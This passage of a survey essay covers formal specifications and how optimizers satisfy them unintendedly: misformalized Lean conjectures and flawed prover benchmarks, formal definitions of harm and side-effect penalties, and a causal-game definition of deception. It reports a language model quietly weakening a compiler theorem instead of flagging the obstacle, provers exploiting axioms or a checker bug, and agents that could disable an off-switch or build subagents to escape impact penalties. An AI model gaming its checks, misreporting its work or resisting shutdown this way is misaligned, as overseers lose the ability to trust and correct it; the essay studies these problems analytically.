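Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried their system on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A language model selected 500 of 2,649 open conjectures and translated them into Lean. A software upgrade made eight unusable, leaving 492. To guard against misformalization, the system had to prove "test lemmas" before attempting a conjecture, confirming that the formal definition of a sequence produces the first few terms listed in the encyclopedia.

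One of the sequences counts the nonempty subsets of {1, 2, …, n} whose average is a whole number. It begins 1, 2, 5. The third term is 5 because only two of the seven nonempty subsets of {1, 2, 3} fail, namely {1, 2} and {2, 3}. If someone defined the sequence wrongly, for example by starting the set at 0, checking the first terms would probably reveal the mistake. But a test lemma checks only the definition of the sequence, so the conjecture about it may still omit a condition or use "for some n" instead of "for every n".

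The system proved 44 of the conjectures, but two accounts differ on how this number relates to misformalization. Tsoukalas and colleagues count only conjectures that passed a manual review, in which people checked that the Lean statement was right and that nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the review may have rejected other proofs. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures the system had resolved and found no misformalizations, which implies that they removed none.

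On both accounts, the 44 proofs are of the intended conjectures. The accounts differ on whether the review rejected any other proofs, and therefore on how well the test lemmas worked. If it rejected none, the test lemmas worked for every solved conjecture. If it rejected some, we can't calculate the failure rate, because Tsoukalas and colleagues don't say how many. We can't tell from the public files which account is right, since they contain only 38 of the proofs.

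Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose language models equipped with a simple set of tools. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Adamczewski did not recheck the translations and thinks some are probably wrong. A second checking program, run on the same submissions, lowered the total to 144. It confirmed two proofs that the first program had rejected for lack of computing resources, but did not confirm the submissions for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect.

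### The 291 corrected statements

The Formal Conjectures collection contains 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Its maintainers have corrected 291 misformalizations, which Firsching and colleagues divide into six types.

| Type | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced bracket changes what a limit applies to |
| Semantic | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" includes the zeros above a polynomial's degree, so no polynomial qualifies |
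| Misrepresentation | 140 | The translation omits a condition that the source contains |
| Implicit convention | 23 | The source means "for all large N", but the formula covers every N |
| Reporting | 15 | "At most" disappears when a later paper repeats the problem |
| Mathematical | 1 | The source itself omits a condition that the problem needs |

The first three types, which account for 87 per cent of cases, are errors in translating a clear source. None of the six types involves a permuted interpretation of the kind in Putnam's theorem. Most are ordinary drafting mistakes, and correcting them changes which mathematical facts would make the statement true.

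The single mathematical error shows how a small omission can make a hard problem trivial. Erdős problem #728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. Both a and b must be larger than some small fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. The source left out the condition that a + b exceed n by only a little. Without that limit, we can set b equal to n and choose a large a. Both products then equal n! × a!, so the first divides the second.

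Firsching and colleagues regularly run automated provers on the whole collection to find both proofs and disproofs. They report that manual inspection of the results "primarily reveals misformalizations". In one graph theory problem, AlphaProof found a trivial solution that depended on a missing "at most".

### Flawed benchmarks and false scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five sets of Lean problems that researchers use to compare provers. They wrote programs to detect common mistakes and ran them on 13 versions of these sets, about 10,000 problems in total, which produced 4,833 findings. This is not the number of defective problems, because some versions share problems and most findings are only warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor is nonzero.

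The programs mechanically certified a defect in 398 cases. Half of these seem to be a single kind of mistake in one set, ProverBench, which contains 199 uses of unproved assumptions. If a file assumes a statement as an axiom, a prover can "prove" it by citing the axiom. The programs also found 79 counterexamples, each showing that a supposed theorem is false as written.

Some statements were vacuous. In an early version of a problem in the CombiBench set, N was supposed to be the shortest period of a repeating sequence, so the formalizers assumed that no smaller number is a period. But they forgot to exclude zero, which is a period of every sequence. The assumptions therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could derive any conclusion from them.

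Mistakes like this raise a prover's score, while others lower it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected by hand 20 unprovable problem statements on which two provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three of the problems and the other solved two. They also found that the provers did worse on a version of the ProofNet set in which people had strengthened weak statements than on the original. A total score can hide both effects because they partly cancel out.

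### Provers that write their own statements

AlphaProof Nexus could not alter its target theorem, but it could write intermediate results, called lemmas. When it failed on a problem, it had often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, despite an explicit instruction not to do this. The checker did not accept these attempts because the lemma still contained the placeholder "sorry".

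A language model can do more damage when it controls the theorem statements. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a proof about a compiler, a program that translates other programs, in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The model produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, with human guidance and a human proof about a related translation as a template.

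One aim was to prove that a program that runs forever still does so after translation. The usual method gives each program a budget of steps. If the original program uses up its budget, one must show that the translated program uses up some budget at least as large. That claim was false here, because the translation can make programs faster. For example, applying one variable to another took three steps before translation and two after.

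The language model deleted "at least as large" from the statement and chose a budget of zero instead of reporting the problem. Any program uses up a budget of zero, so the new statement was trivial. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change when the main theorem needed the stronger result. The model was able to identify the obstacle, since it also found a counterexample to the original statement and wrote a comment explaining the difficulty. The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate.

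This was an edit to the specification, one of the three routes to an unintended solution described earlier, rather than a second meaning found in the original statement. A fairly simple remedy is for a person to write or approve the statement and for a program to check that it is unchanged. This does not help if the approved statement is wrong, as in the density cases.

A flaw in the checker requires a different repair, because the formal statement can be correct even though the checker has accepted something that does not prove it. Until 2025, a bug in Lean let one command report success without producing a properly checked theorem, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three supposed proofs by the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on it. The kernel itself can also have bugs, and Firsching and colleagues mention one exploit that developers have since fixed.

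### Why the solved problems include so many flawed ones

A missing condition often makes a statement easy to prove or refute. If mathematicians have failed to solve the intended problem for fifty years, a prover is much more likely to settle the flawed version than the original. Flawed statements are therefore more common among the solved problems than in the whole collection. Adamczewski also expects misformalized conjectures to be easier to resolve, but argues that this probably does not favour one language model much over another, so comparing them is still useful.

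Firsching and colleagues audited a sample of 100 statements, none of them open conjectures, and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were valid problems at least as hard as the intended ones, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. A prover that may submit either a proof or a disproof could find the unprovable and weaker statements easy, which gives a rough estimate of seven exploitable statements in a hundred.

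Suppose that 70 of 1,000 open problems have flawed formal statements that are easy to settle, and that a prover settles half of those 70. Suppose that it also settles 2.5 per cent of the other 930, which is close to AlphaProof Nexus's success rate on the Erdős problems. It then has 35 results about flawed statements and about 23 others, so about 60 per cent of its apparent successes don't answer the intended question. The assumption that it settles half the flawed statements is a guess, but if it settled only a quarter, the share would still be about 43 per cent.

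A stronger prover might settle all 70 flawed statements and 279 of the others, or 30 per cent. Flawed statements would then make up only 20 per cent of its successes, although it settles twice as many of them as the weaker prover. In the workshop example with scores up to 1.1, more search made the robot almost certain to choose an unintended plan. A prover has no comparable reason to prefer a flawed statement once it can solve the intended one, because a valid proof of an easier statement earns no extra points. There is also usually an intended solution to find, since either the intended statement or its negation has a proof unless the axioms leave the statement undecided.

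This makes the reports of misformalization less alarming than they may seem. If most of the statements a prover solves turn out to be flawed, the main reason may be that the correct ones are still too hard for it. This doesn't mean that the prover was looking for mistakes, or that it will keep producing mostly unintended solutions as it improves.

### Intended results and repaired statements

Many machine proofs settle the intended question. After each of AlphaProof Nexus's nine Erdős solutions, experts on the team confirmed that the Lean statement matched the original problem. One of these problems, #12(i), dates from 1970 and had been the subject of several papers. The problem is to find an infinite set of whole numbers that is fairly dense, but in which no number divides the sum of two larger ones. The system constructed such a set, and the reasoning is short enough for a mathematician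 to follow in ordinary language.

Formal Conjectures has also helped confirm some of the year's most prominent results, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on polynomial maps, a solution of the Hopf problem on the six-dimensional sphere, and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In all three cases, the collection already contained a formal statement of the problem, which the proof had to match. This prevents anyone from adjusting the statement to suit the proof, but it doesn't guarantee that the original statement was right.

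It can be hard to tell whether a proof is of the intended statement. In 2025, the AI system Aristotle proved a Lean version of Erdős problem #124. Firsching and colleagues say that this version contained an unintended extra assumption but that the proof did not use it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the same result as a trivial proof of a weaker problem than Erdős intended. These descriptions give different impressions of what Aristotle achieved, but they are compatible if the statement was also weak in some other respect, because an unused assumption does not weaken the result.

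Because provers tend to settle flawed statements first, they are useful for repairing specifications. A quick proof of a supposedly hard conjecture is a reason to reread the conjecture, and the two density corrections came about this way. Like Alloy's counterexamples, such a proof gives a person something definite to examine, in this case a list of the conditions the argument did and did not need. Firsching and colleagues now run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them.

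Asking a language model to compare the formal and informal statements is less precise, at least on older evidence. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, many with known errors. It detected 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct. Proof search, by contrast, can miss a statement that is wrong but no easier to prove, like seven of the 14 in the audit, because a prover has no more success with it than with the intended problem.

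### What does not carry over to harm and honesty

Ben Green could say what he had meant by his own problem, which made the correct statement clear. Nobody has the same authority over the word "harm", so when people disagree about an edge case, someone has to decide what the word should cover, which is a different task from correcting a translation.

Test lemmas would also be less informative for a definition of harm. The definition could be checked against agreed verdicts on past accidents, much as a definition of a sequence is checked against its first terms, and one that got them wrong would clearly need work. But passing may be only weak evidence that the definition is right. Natural, upper and lower density agree on every set that has a natural density, so test lemmas about such sets could not have revealed the mistakes in #125 and #741(i). Similarly, past accidents could not distinguish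 between definitions of harm that differ only on untried plans. The useful tests are the unusual cases, which people are least likely to think of in advance.

Lean's kernel can check a proof using only what is inside the computer, but a checker for harm has to rely on sensors, human reports or a model of the world, all of which can be wrong even if the definition of harm is perfect. Unlike a prover, a robot rewarded for cutting planks may also have a reason to prefer unintended solutions, so these won't necessarily become a smaller share of the solutions it finds as it becomes more capable.

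Mathematicians can also inspect a proof before anyone relies on it. The mistake about density used some computing time and led to a better question. A robot that finds an unintended solution to a definition of harm may carry it out before anyone looks. Its owner could require it to submit plans for approval first, but a plan is harder to inspect than a proof, because the harm may come from a consequence left out of the plan, while a formal proof contains every step its conclusion depends on. Honesty is harder still to check, since the inspector may have to rely on the system's own answers to find out what it knows.

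## Formal definitions of harm and how they can be satisfied without preventing it

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined robots bound by a First Law, which forbids them to injure people or, through inaction, let people come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to put part of this law into a form that a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, could follow. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

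Their planner works with lists of conditions to protect. Under a "dont-disturb" constraint, the agent must not make a listed condition false, even if it then can't reach its goal. Under a "restore" constraint, the agent must undo its changes by the time it finishes, unless doing so conflicts with the goal. The planner can detect threats to these constraints fairly quickly and look for extra steps that avert them.

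Suppose the workshop owner writes a restore constraint for "the blade guard is on". The robot can take the guard off, cut planks beside Ben all morning and put the guard back before it stops. This satisfies the constraint by changing the world, without changing the meaning of any word in it. The owner can fix this by using dont-disturb instead, but neither constraint protects anything the owner forgot to list, such as Ben's hearing. The owner wouldn't need a list if the robot had a general definition of harm.

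### Harm compared with a default action

On the account of harm that philosophers most widely accept, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Leaving out the background circumstances, the harm done by an action *a* with outcome *y*, compared with a default action *ā*, is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y))

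U is the affected person's utility, a number for how well off she is. The sum runs over the outcomes y\* that the default action might have had, and P(y\* | a, y) is the probability of each, given what actually happened. The "max" counts only cases in which the default would have been better, so a benefit to one patient can't cancel a harm to another.

The main example Richens and colleagues give is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so an algorithm that considers only survival rates can't tell them apart. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while treatment 2 does so in 10 per cent of cases if, as they assume, the fatal reaction is equally common among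 patients who would and would not have recovered untreated.

That comparison uses "no treatment" as the default. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the same assumptions give the following expected harms for other defaults.

| Action taken | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

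Each treatment harms nobody when it is the default, and treatment 1 does more harm than treatment 2 when treatment 2 is the default. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that a doctor clearly harms a patient who has a rare and terrible reaction to standard practice. If standard practice is the default, however, the doctor is counted as having done no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, like the control group in a drug trial, and that the natural baseline here is no treatment.

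This is a reasonable reply for a researcher who asks one question at a time, but a specification has to settle the default in advance. Suppose a hospital defines the default as "whatever doctors usually prescribe", and an AI system writes most of the prescriptions. By recommending treatment 2 often enough, the system makes it the default, and the expected harm falls from 0.10 to 0 while the same patients die. The system has changed the prescribing habits that the definition of "harm" depends on. The hospital could prevent this by naming the default treatment.

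The choice of causal model can also lower the measured harm. No trial can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so survival rates alone don't show how many of the patients who died from treatment 2 would otherwise have lived. It could be none, all, or any number in between, so the expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. A system that can choose the causal model can pick one in which the expected harm is 0. A cautious specification would use the highest harm compatible with the data, and Richens and colleagues describe how to calculate such upper bounds.

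### Harm as a price

To make an algorithm avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from its objective:

V = U − λh

where λ is the degree of harm aversion. They applied this to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model of how symptoms respond to the dose. The best dose for average symptoms was 19.3 milligrams a day, and it fell to 17.3 milligrams with λ = 100. They measured harm against taking no drug. A suitably reduced dose caused 90 per cent less expected harm than the 19.3-milligram dose and lost only 2 per cent of its average benefit.

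The same paper also proves a theorem about objectives that depend only on the action and its outcome, not on what would have happened otherwise. For any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the best-scoring policy needlessly harmful, even if the system retrains after the change. A policy is needlessly harmful if another action would have served the person at least as well with less expected harm. The theorem requires at least two actions besides the default, and the best outcome of each action must beat the worst outcome of every other. Maximizing V with a positive λ is never needlessly harmful.

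Like the theorem of Skalse and colleagues on hackable proxies, this one proves that a bad case exists, but not that it is likely. The guarantee for V also holds only relative to the chosen default and the correct causal model, so it doesn't close the loopholes in the hospital example.

A penalty also permits any harm that is outweighed by a large enough benefit. In another example from the same paper, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply it by up to 20, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. With λ = 10, the assistant multiplies the investment by 20, because an average return of $2,000 minus a penalty of about $1,583 is still more than $110. Alice then loses money in about one case in six, and her loss is 20 times what it would have been without the assistant. The assistant prefers the safe trade only if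 λ is above about 12. If some harms are unacceptable however large the benefit, the specification also needs a fixed limit on them.

### Preemption and omission

Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the formula gives a harm of zero. Philosophers call this problem preemption, and a planner can create it deliberately. If the robot's fastest plan injures Ben, the robot can first program a second machine to injure him at noon unless he is already injured, and then carry out its own plan at 11.59.

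If the owner applies the formula to each step separately, neither step counts as harmful. Without the programming, the robot would still have injured Ben at 11.59, and without the robot's action at 11.59, the second machine would have injured him at noon. The robot has again changed only the world. One repair is to compare the whole plan with doing nothing throughout, which would have left Ben unharmed.

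Another approach, from Richens and colleagues, is to measure harm along selected causal paths. In the golf clubs example, we keep Eve's behaviour as it actually was, so she steals nothing, and ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs. Bob would still have them, so Alice harmed him.

Someone still has to choose which paths to include, and the causal model doesn't always determine the choice. In one case, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents Eve from stealing both. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice can spare him only by shooting him. Richens and colleagues give the two cases identical causal models and utilities. They want to count the theft as harm and the shooting as no harm overall, so they ignore Alice's effect on Eve in the first case and include it in the second. A formula that used only the model and the utilities would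 have to give the same result for both cases.

Omission is easier to handle. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, the natural default is that she keeps them, so she does no harm. If she is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so withholding them is harm. In the workshop, if the robot's default is to do nothing, it causes no harm under the formula by failing to act when Ben's sleeve catches in the saw. The owner can make pressing the emergency stop the default in such situations, provided the robot can recognise them.

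### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility *d* instead of a default action. An action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. the person's utility in the actual outcome is below *d*;
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

This definition tests causation by changing the action while holding some other facts as they actually were. For example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. The cannonball did not in fact kill him. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. The definition also counts the robot's action at 11.59 as harm, because the second machine did not in fact injure Ben.

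The definition handles omissions through the default utility, *d*. Suppose a waiter's utility is 0.6 with a tip and 0.5 without one. In the United States, where waiters expect tips, *d* might be 0.6, and a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter. In much of Europe, *d* might be 0.5, and the same customer does no harm because the waiter's utility is not below the default. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage and give no general method for choosing *d*.

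An optimizer could exploit the threshold. If Ben's utility is 0.9 and *d* is 0.5, the robot can take anything from him that leaves his utility at 0.5 or above. Richens and colleagues make a related point about a lottery winner who is hardly in a bad state after a thief takes half the prize. One repair is to set *d* to each person's utility before the robot acts, which Beckers and colleagues permit because they let the default depend on circumstances. But then theft counts as harmless whenever somebody else reimburses the victim, another of Richens and colleagues' counterexamples.

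The definition can also count a decision as harm when it made no difference to the outcome. Suppose an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy sharpshooter then kills. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. But if we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harm. This kind of mistake makes a specification too strict, which may be a nuisance but doesn't cause it to miss any injuries.

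Another loophole is the choice of which alternatives to include in the model. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. His utility is 0.5 after hitting the fence, 0 after hitting the car and 1 if he is unhurt. With *d* = 1, the car harmed Bob. Strict harm also requires that the alternative would not have turned out worse. The car did not strictly harm Bob, because the manufacturer gave it only one alternative to hitting the fence, which was to do nothing and hit the stationary car.

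Bob thinks he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him. A system that must avoid strict harm but writes the model's list of options itself can therefore satisfy the definition by leaving out the safest option. The obvious fix is to have someone else write the list.

### Penalties for side effects

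All these definitions require a measure of how well off people are. Side-effect penalties are meant to work without one by discouraging the agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d(s; s′), where d measures how far the actual state *s* deviates from a baseline state s′, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the deviation by

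d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_z max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

where |S| is the number of possible states. R(s; z) describes how easily the agent can get from *s* to *z*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, smaller if the journey takes more steps, and 0 if the journey is impossible. Breaking a vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the agent has a reason to walk around it even if nobody mentioned vases.

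Attainable utility preservation measures changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* as

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

∅ means doing nothing, and Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*. The agent subtracts λ × Penalty/Scale from its reward, where Scale is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). The auxiliary goals can be random, because damage to the surroundings tends to interfere with many goals at once. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

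Both groups tested their penalties in gridworlds, simulated worlds made of a few squares. In one of them, the shortest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. An agent without a penalty takes this route. Agents with either penalty take a slightly longer one that leaves the box recoverable, even though their objectives don't mention boxes.

But the results depend heavily on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues scored behaviour from 0 (unwanted) to 1 (the best possible) and averaged each result over 20 training runs. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. An agent with either penalty, using the starting state as the baseline, scored 0 because it took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, which would be irreversible.

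Comparing the actual state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted seems better, but it can lead to offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good effects of its own actions. In another test environment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. With the standard, discounted form of relative reachability, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to be smashed. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in this environment. In the workshop, a robot rewarded for switching off an unattended saw would likewise have a reason to switch it on again.

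This is an unintended solution to the safety penalty itself. The robot reduces the penalty by changing the world, while the terms in the specification keep their meaning. The stepwise baseline fixes this by comparing the actual state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for rescuing the vase, at the moment of the rescue, and gains nothing by undoing it.

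| Baseline | Unwanted behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the starting state | stops other people from changing things | taking the sushi |
| the agent never acts | undoes its own good work | putting the vase back |
| the agent skips its latest action | ignores damage that doing nothing would also cause | spilling coffee in a car |

In a thought experiment by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road with coffee in the car. Doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash that spills the coffee anyway, so a penalty measured against doing nothing doesn't increase when the agent spills it. They suggest "keep following the road" as a better baseline, but this kind of baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

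The stepwise baseline also misses delayed damage unless the agent looks ahead. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at once incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the next step. If the agent instead simulates doing nothing until the shutdown, the penalty is about 250.

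To discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown, the penalty has to cover gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that stays on can achieve more than one that is switched off. Turner and colleagues' full method, with the stepwise baseline, simulation and penalties for both gains and losses, achieved the best outcome in all five of their gridworlds. Each of the six other agents they compared failed in at least one. But Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making desirable changes.

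### An agent that builds another agent

Passing five small tests doesn't rule out loopholes that appear only in larger environments. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) argues that an agent could escape attainable utility preservation by building a second agent. In Armstrong's gridworld, agent A earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and its only auxiliary goal is for a robot to reach a red one. A assembles another robot from parts lying nearby, programs it to wait two turns and then pursue A's goal by any means, and switches it on.

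At every step, A could have walked to the red button just as quickly as before, so the penalty is zero. A then does nothing forever, which incurs no penalty under the stepwise baseline, and the penalty doesn't restrict what the new robot does. Every word keeps its meaning, since A's own abilities really are the same.

Simulating further ahead does not always help. If the simulation assumes that A will follow a certain policy, A can program the new robot to preserve A's abilities as long as A follows that policy, and to act freely otherwise. This trick fails if the simulated policy is to do nothing, because A actually does nothing. But A is then in effect comparing the world with one in which it never acts again. Under that baseline, a subagent can still help A avoid the penalty for gaining power, though avoiding the penalty for losing power is much harder. Armstrong therefore thinks the loophole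 weakens attainable utility preservation more than relative reachability, which usually penalizes only losses.

One possible repair is to include the new robot's abilities in the penalty. This requires defining "subagent", which is hard. A boulder rolling towards the blue button would serve A just as well as a robot programmed to go there, but it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved with other goals.

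Armstrong shows that the loophole exists in a world built to illustrate it, but no trained agent has found it there. With many auxiliary goals, A would have to satisfy many constraints at once while building the robot. Armstrong expects a highly intelligent agent to manage this, because a human already has in simple cases. In the comments on the essay, one reader concludes that robust measures will have to include details of the agent's particular environment. Turner disagrees, replying that simple measures have already scaled to complex environments.

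### Young's entropy argument

So far, each definition has had its own loophole and, in most cases, its own repair. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that this process can never end in a complete specification. Let O be the true classification of a situation as harmful or harmless, and I the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) is the average uncertainty about O, measured in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) is the part of that uncertainty that the specification removes. Young's theorem is that

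I(O; I) < H(O)

whenever the truth about harm is external to the specification.

The inequality holds for any two variables if < is replaced with ≤, so the theorem depends entirely on the inequality being strict. Young's proof asserts that O must contain information that is not in I because O is external, but that is what needs proving. The result of a fair coin toss is external to a notebook, but once someone writes it down, the notebook contains all of that information, and both sides of the inequality equal one bit.

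A later version, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), adds the condition that H(O) is greater than zero and appeals to the data processing inequality, which states that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The inequality does not imply that processing must lose information, and the coin toss also satisfies the new condition.

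The conclusion may well still be true of harm. If so, the specification is incomplete, but an optimizer can exploit it only if it permits some harmful outcome. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 equally likely situations are harmful. A cautious specification forbids all the harmful situations and 100 harmless ones. A precise specification forbids 99 of the harmful situations and nothing else. Young proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) to measure how well aligned a system is, which we can calculate for both specifications.

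| Specification | Share of the information captured | Harmful situations permitted |
|---|---|---|
| cautious | 57% | 0 |
| precise | 98% | 1 |

The precise specification has a much better ratio, but it is the only one of the two that an optimizer can exploit. If the one harmful situation it permits also has the highest score, a thorough search will choose it. The ratio also doesn't distinguish a perfect specification from one that permits every harmful situation and forbids every harmless one. Both have a ratio of 100 per cent, because in each case we can work out whether a situation is harmful from whether the specification permits it.

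Young's point about ambiguity is stronger. In medical triage, people may disagree about whether treating five patients with moderate injuries does less harm than treating one with severe injuries. No single formula can match everyone's judgement. The workshop owner can get around such disagreement by forbidding whatever anyone would call harm, but in triage that rule would forbid both choices as well as doing nothing.

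Young proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. These limits also specify harm incompletely, but they are like the cautious specification in the table. A weak motor can't crush Ben's hand, however harm is defined. Such limits are much less useful for a system that only gives advice.

### "The Specification Trap"

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues from philosophy that no approach which optimizes towards a formal representation of values can, by itself, produce robust alignment. Robust alignment means that a system keeps the same commitments as it becomes more capable, meets new situations and gains access to tools and resources. The argument has three premises:

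1. Facts about what people choose do not entail what anyone ought to do.
2. Human values are plural, and some have no common scale on which to rank them.
3. Any fixed encoding of values will fail to fit the new situations that an advanced system itself creates.

Spizzirri adds that the usual remedies depend on one another. Learning values from data works only if the data converge, and plural values prevent that. Weighing plural values requires moral grounds that data cannot supply. Both remedies also require concepts with stable meanings.

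The first premise, which comes from David Hume, limits what a system can learn from behaviour alone, but it doesn't stop people from supplying a moral judgement themselves. The workshop owner can decide that nobody should touch a running blade. Spizzirri replies to a similar proposal that assuming a moral framework only moves the problem elsewhere. That is a good reply to someone who wants a complete theory of human values, but the owner needs only one rule that nearly everyone accepts.

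Much the same is true of pluralism. If some values have no common scale, no utility function can rank all outcomes correctly. But a rule about the blade doesn't rank outcomes, so we can write one without deciding how liberty compares with equality. Spizzirri points out that a system must still choose one plan from those the rule permits, and so must weigh values implicitly. That weighing matters for safety only if the rule permits some unacceptable plans.

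The third premise is the most relevant to optimizers. One of Spizzirri's examples is an assistant that must obtain consent before acting. When its designers wrote the rule, explicit approval was a good sign that a user had decided freely. After months of use, the assistant has built an emotional rapport with users, and they approve things they would once have refused. The assistant still satisfies the rule as written, but it has changed the conditions that made approval a useful test. Past cases could not have revealed the problem, because the two meanings of "consent", explicit approval and a free decision, coincided in all of them.

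Such examples make it plausible that many encodings will go wrong, but they can't establish Spizzirri's premise, which covers every encoding. A limit on a motor's force will probably still work after the robot has thought of something new. An encoding can also go wrong by becoming too strict, so to conclude that an optimizer will exploit a specification, one has to show that the specification permits an unacceptable outcome, that the optimizer can reach that outcome, and that its search favours it. Spizzirri's premises don't establish any of these in general, although all three are likely in the consent example.

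Spizzirri also considers updating the encoding continually, but calls the result a moving trap because each new version will also become outdated. How much this matters depends on whether people can react between updates, as with the updated proxies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied. An assistant that changes its users' attitudes over several months may leave time for a correction if somebody notices, but a robot that drags a saw across the floor may not.

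Spizzirri describes the conclusion as a limit on what specifications can achieve, but doesn't consider them useless. As an alternative, Spizzirri suggests letting a system develop values through interaction, somewhat as children do. Spizzirri concedes that people would still have to specify the training environment and success criteria, and that checking whether the resulting values are genuine would be at least as hard as checking specified ones.

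## Formal definitions of honesty and the choice among learned readings

Whether a robot has been honest with Ben depends on what it believes, unlike whether it has injured him. A formal definition of honesty therefore needs a term for the speaker's beliefs, but a trained neural network contains no labelled list of beliefs for that term to refer to. Researchers can define the term through the network's behaviour, or train a second program to find the beliefs inside the network. In the second case, many candidates may fit the data equally well, and training determines which of them "believes" refers to. Honesty is therefore closer to Putnam's puzzle than harm or theorem proving is, because something has to select an interpretation.

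### Deception in a causal game

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception that refers only to behaviour. It uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of who observes what, who decides what and what each party gains, together with the probabilities involved. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state it, an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

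1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T has a false belief about φ;
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome explains its choice of policy. Roughly, if the outcome had been guaranteed, the agent would have been content with some alternative policy.

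In their example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows its type. S defends or retreats, then T sees this action and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gains 2 utility for avoiding an attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. S does best by always defending, and T's best reply is to attack only if S retreats. A weak S then gains 2 by bluffing but would gain only 1 by retreating honestly.

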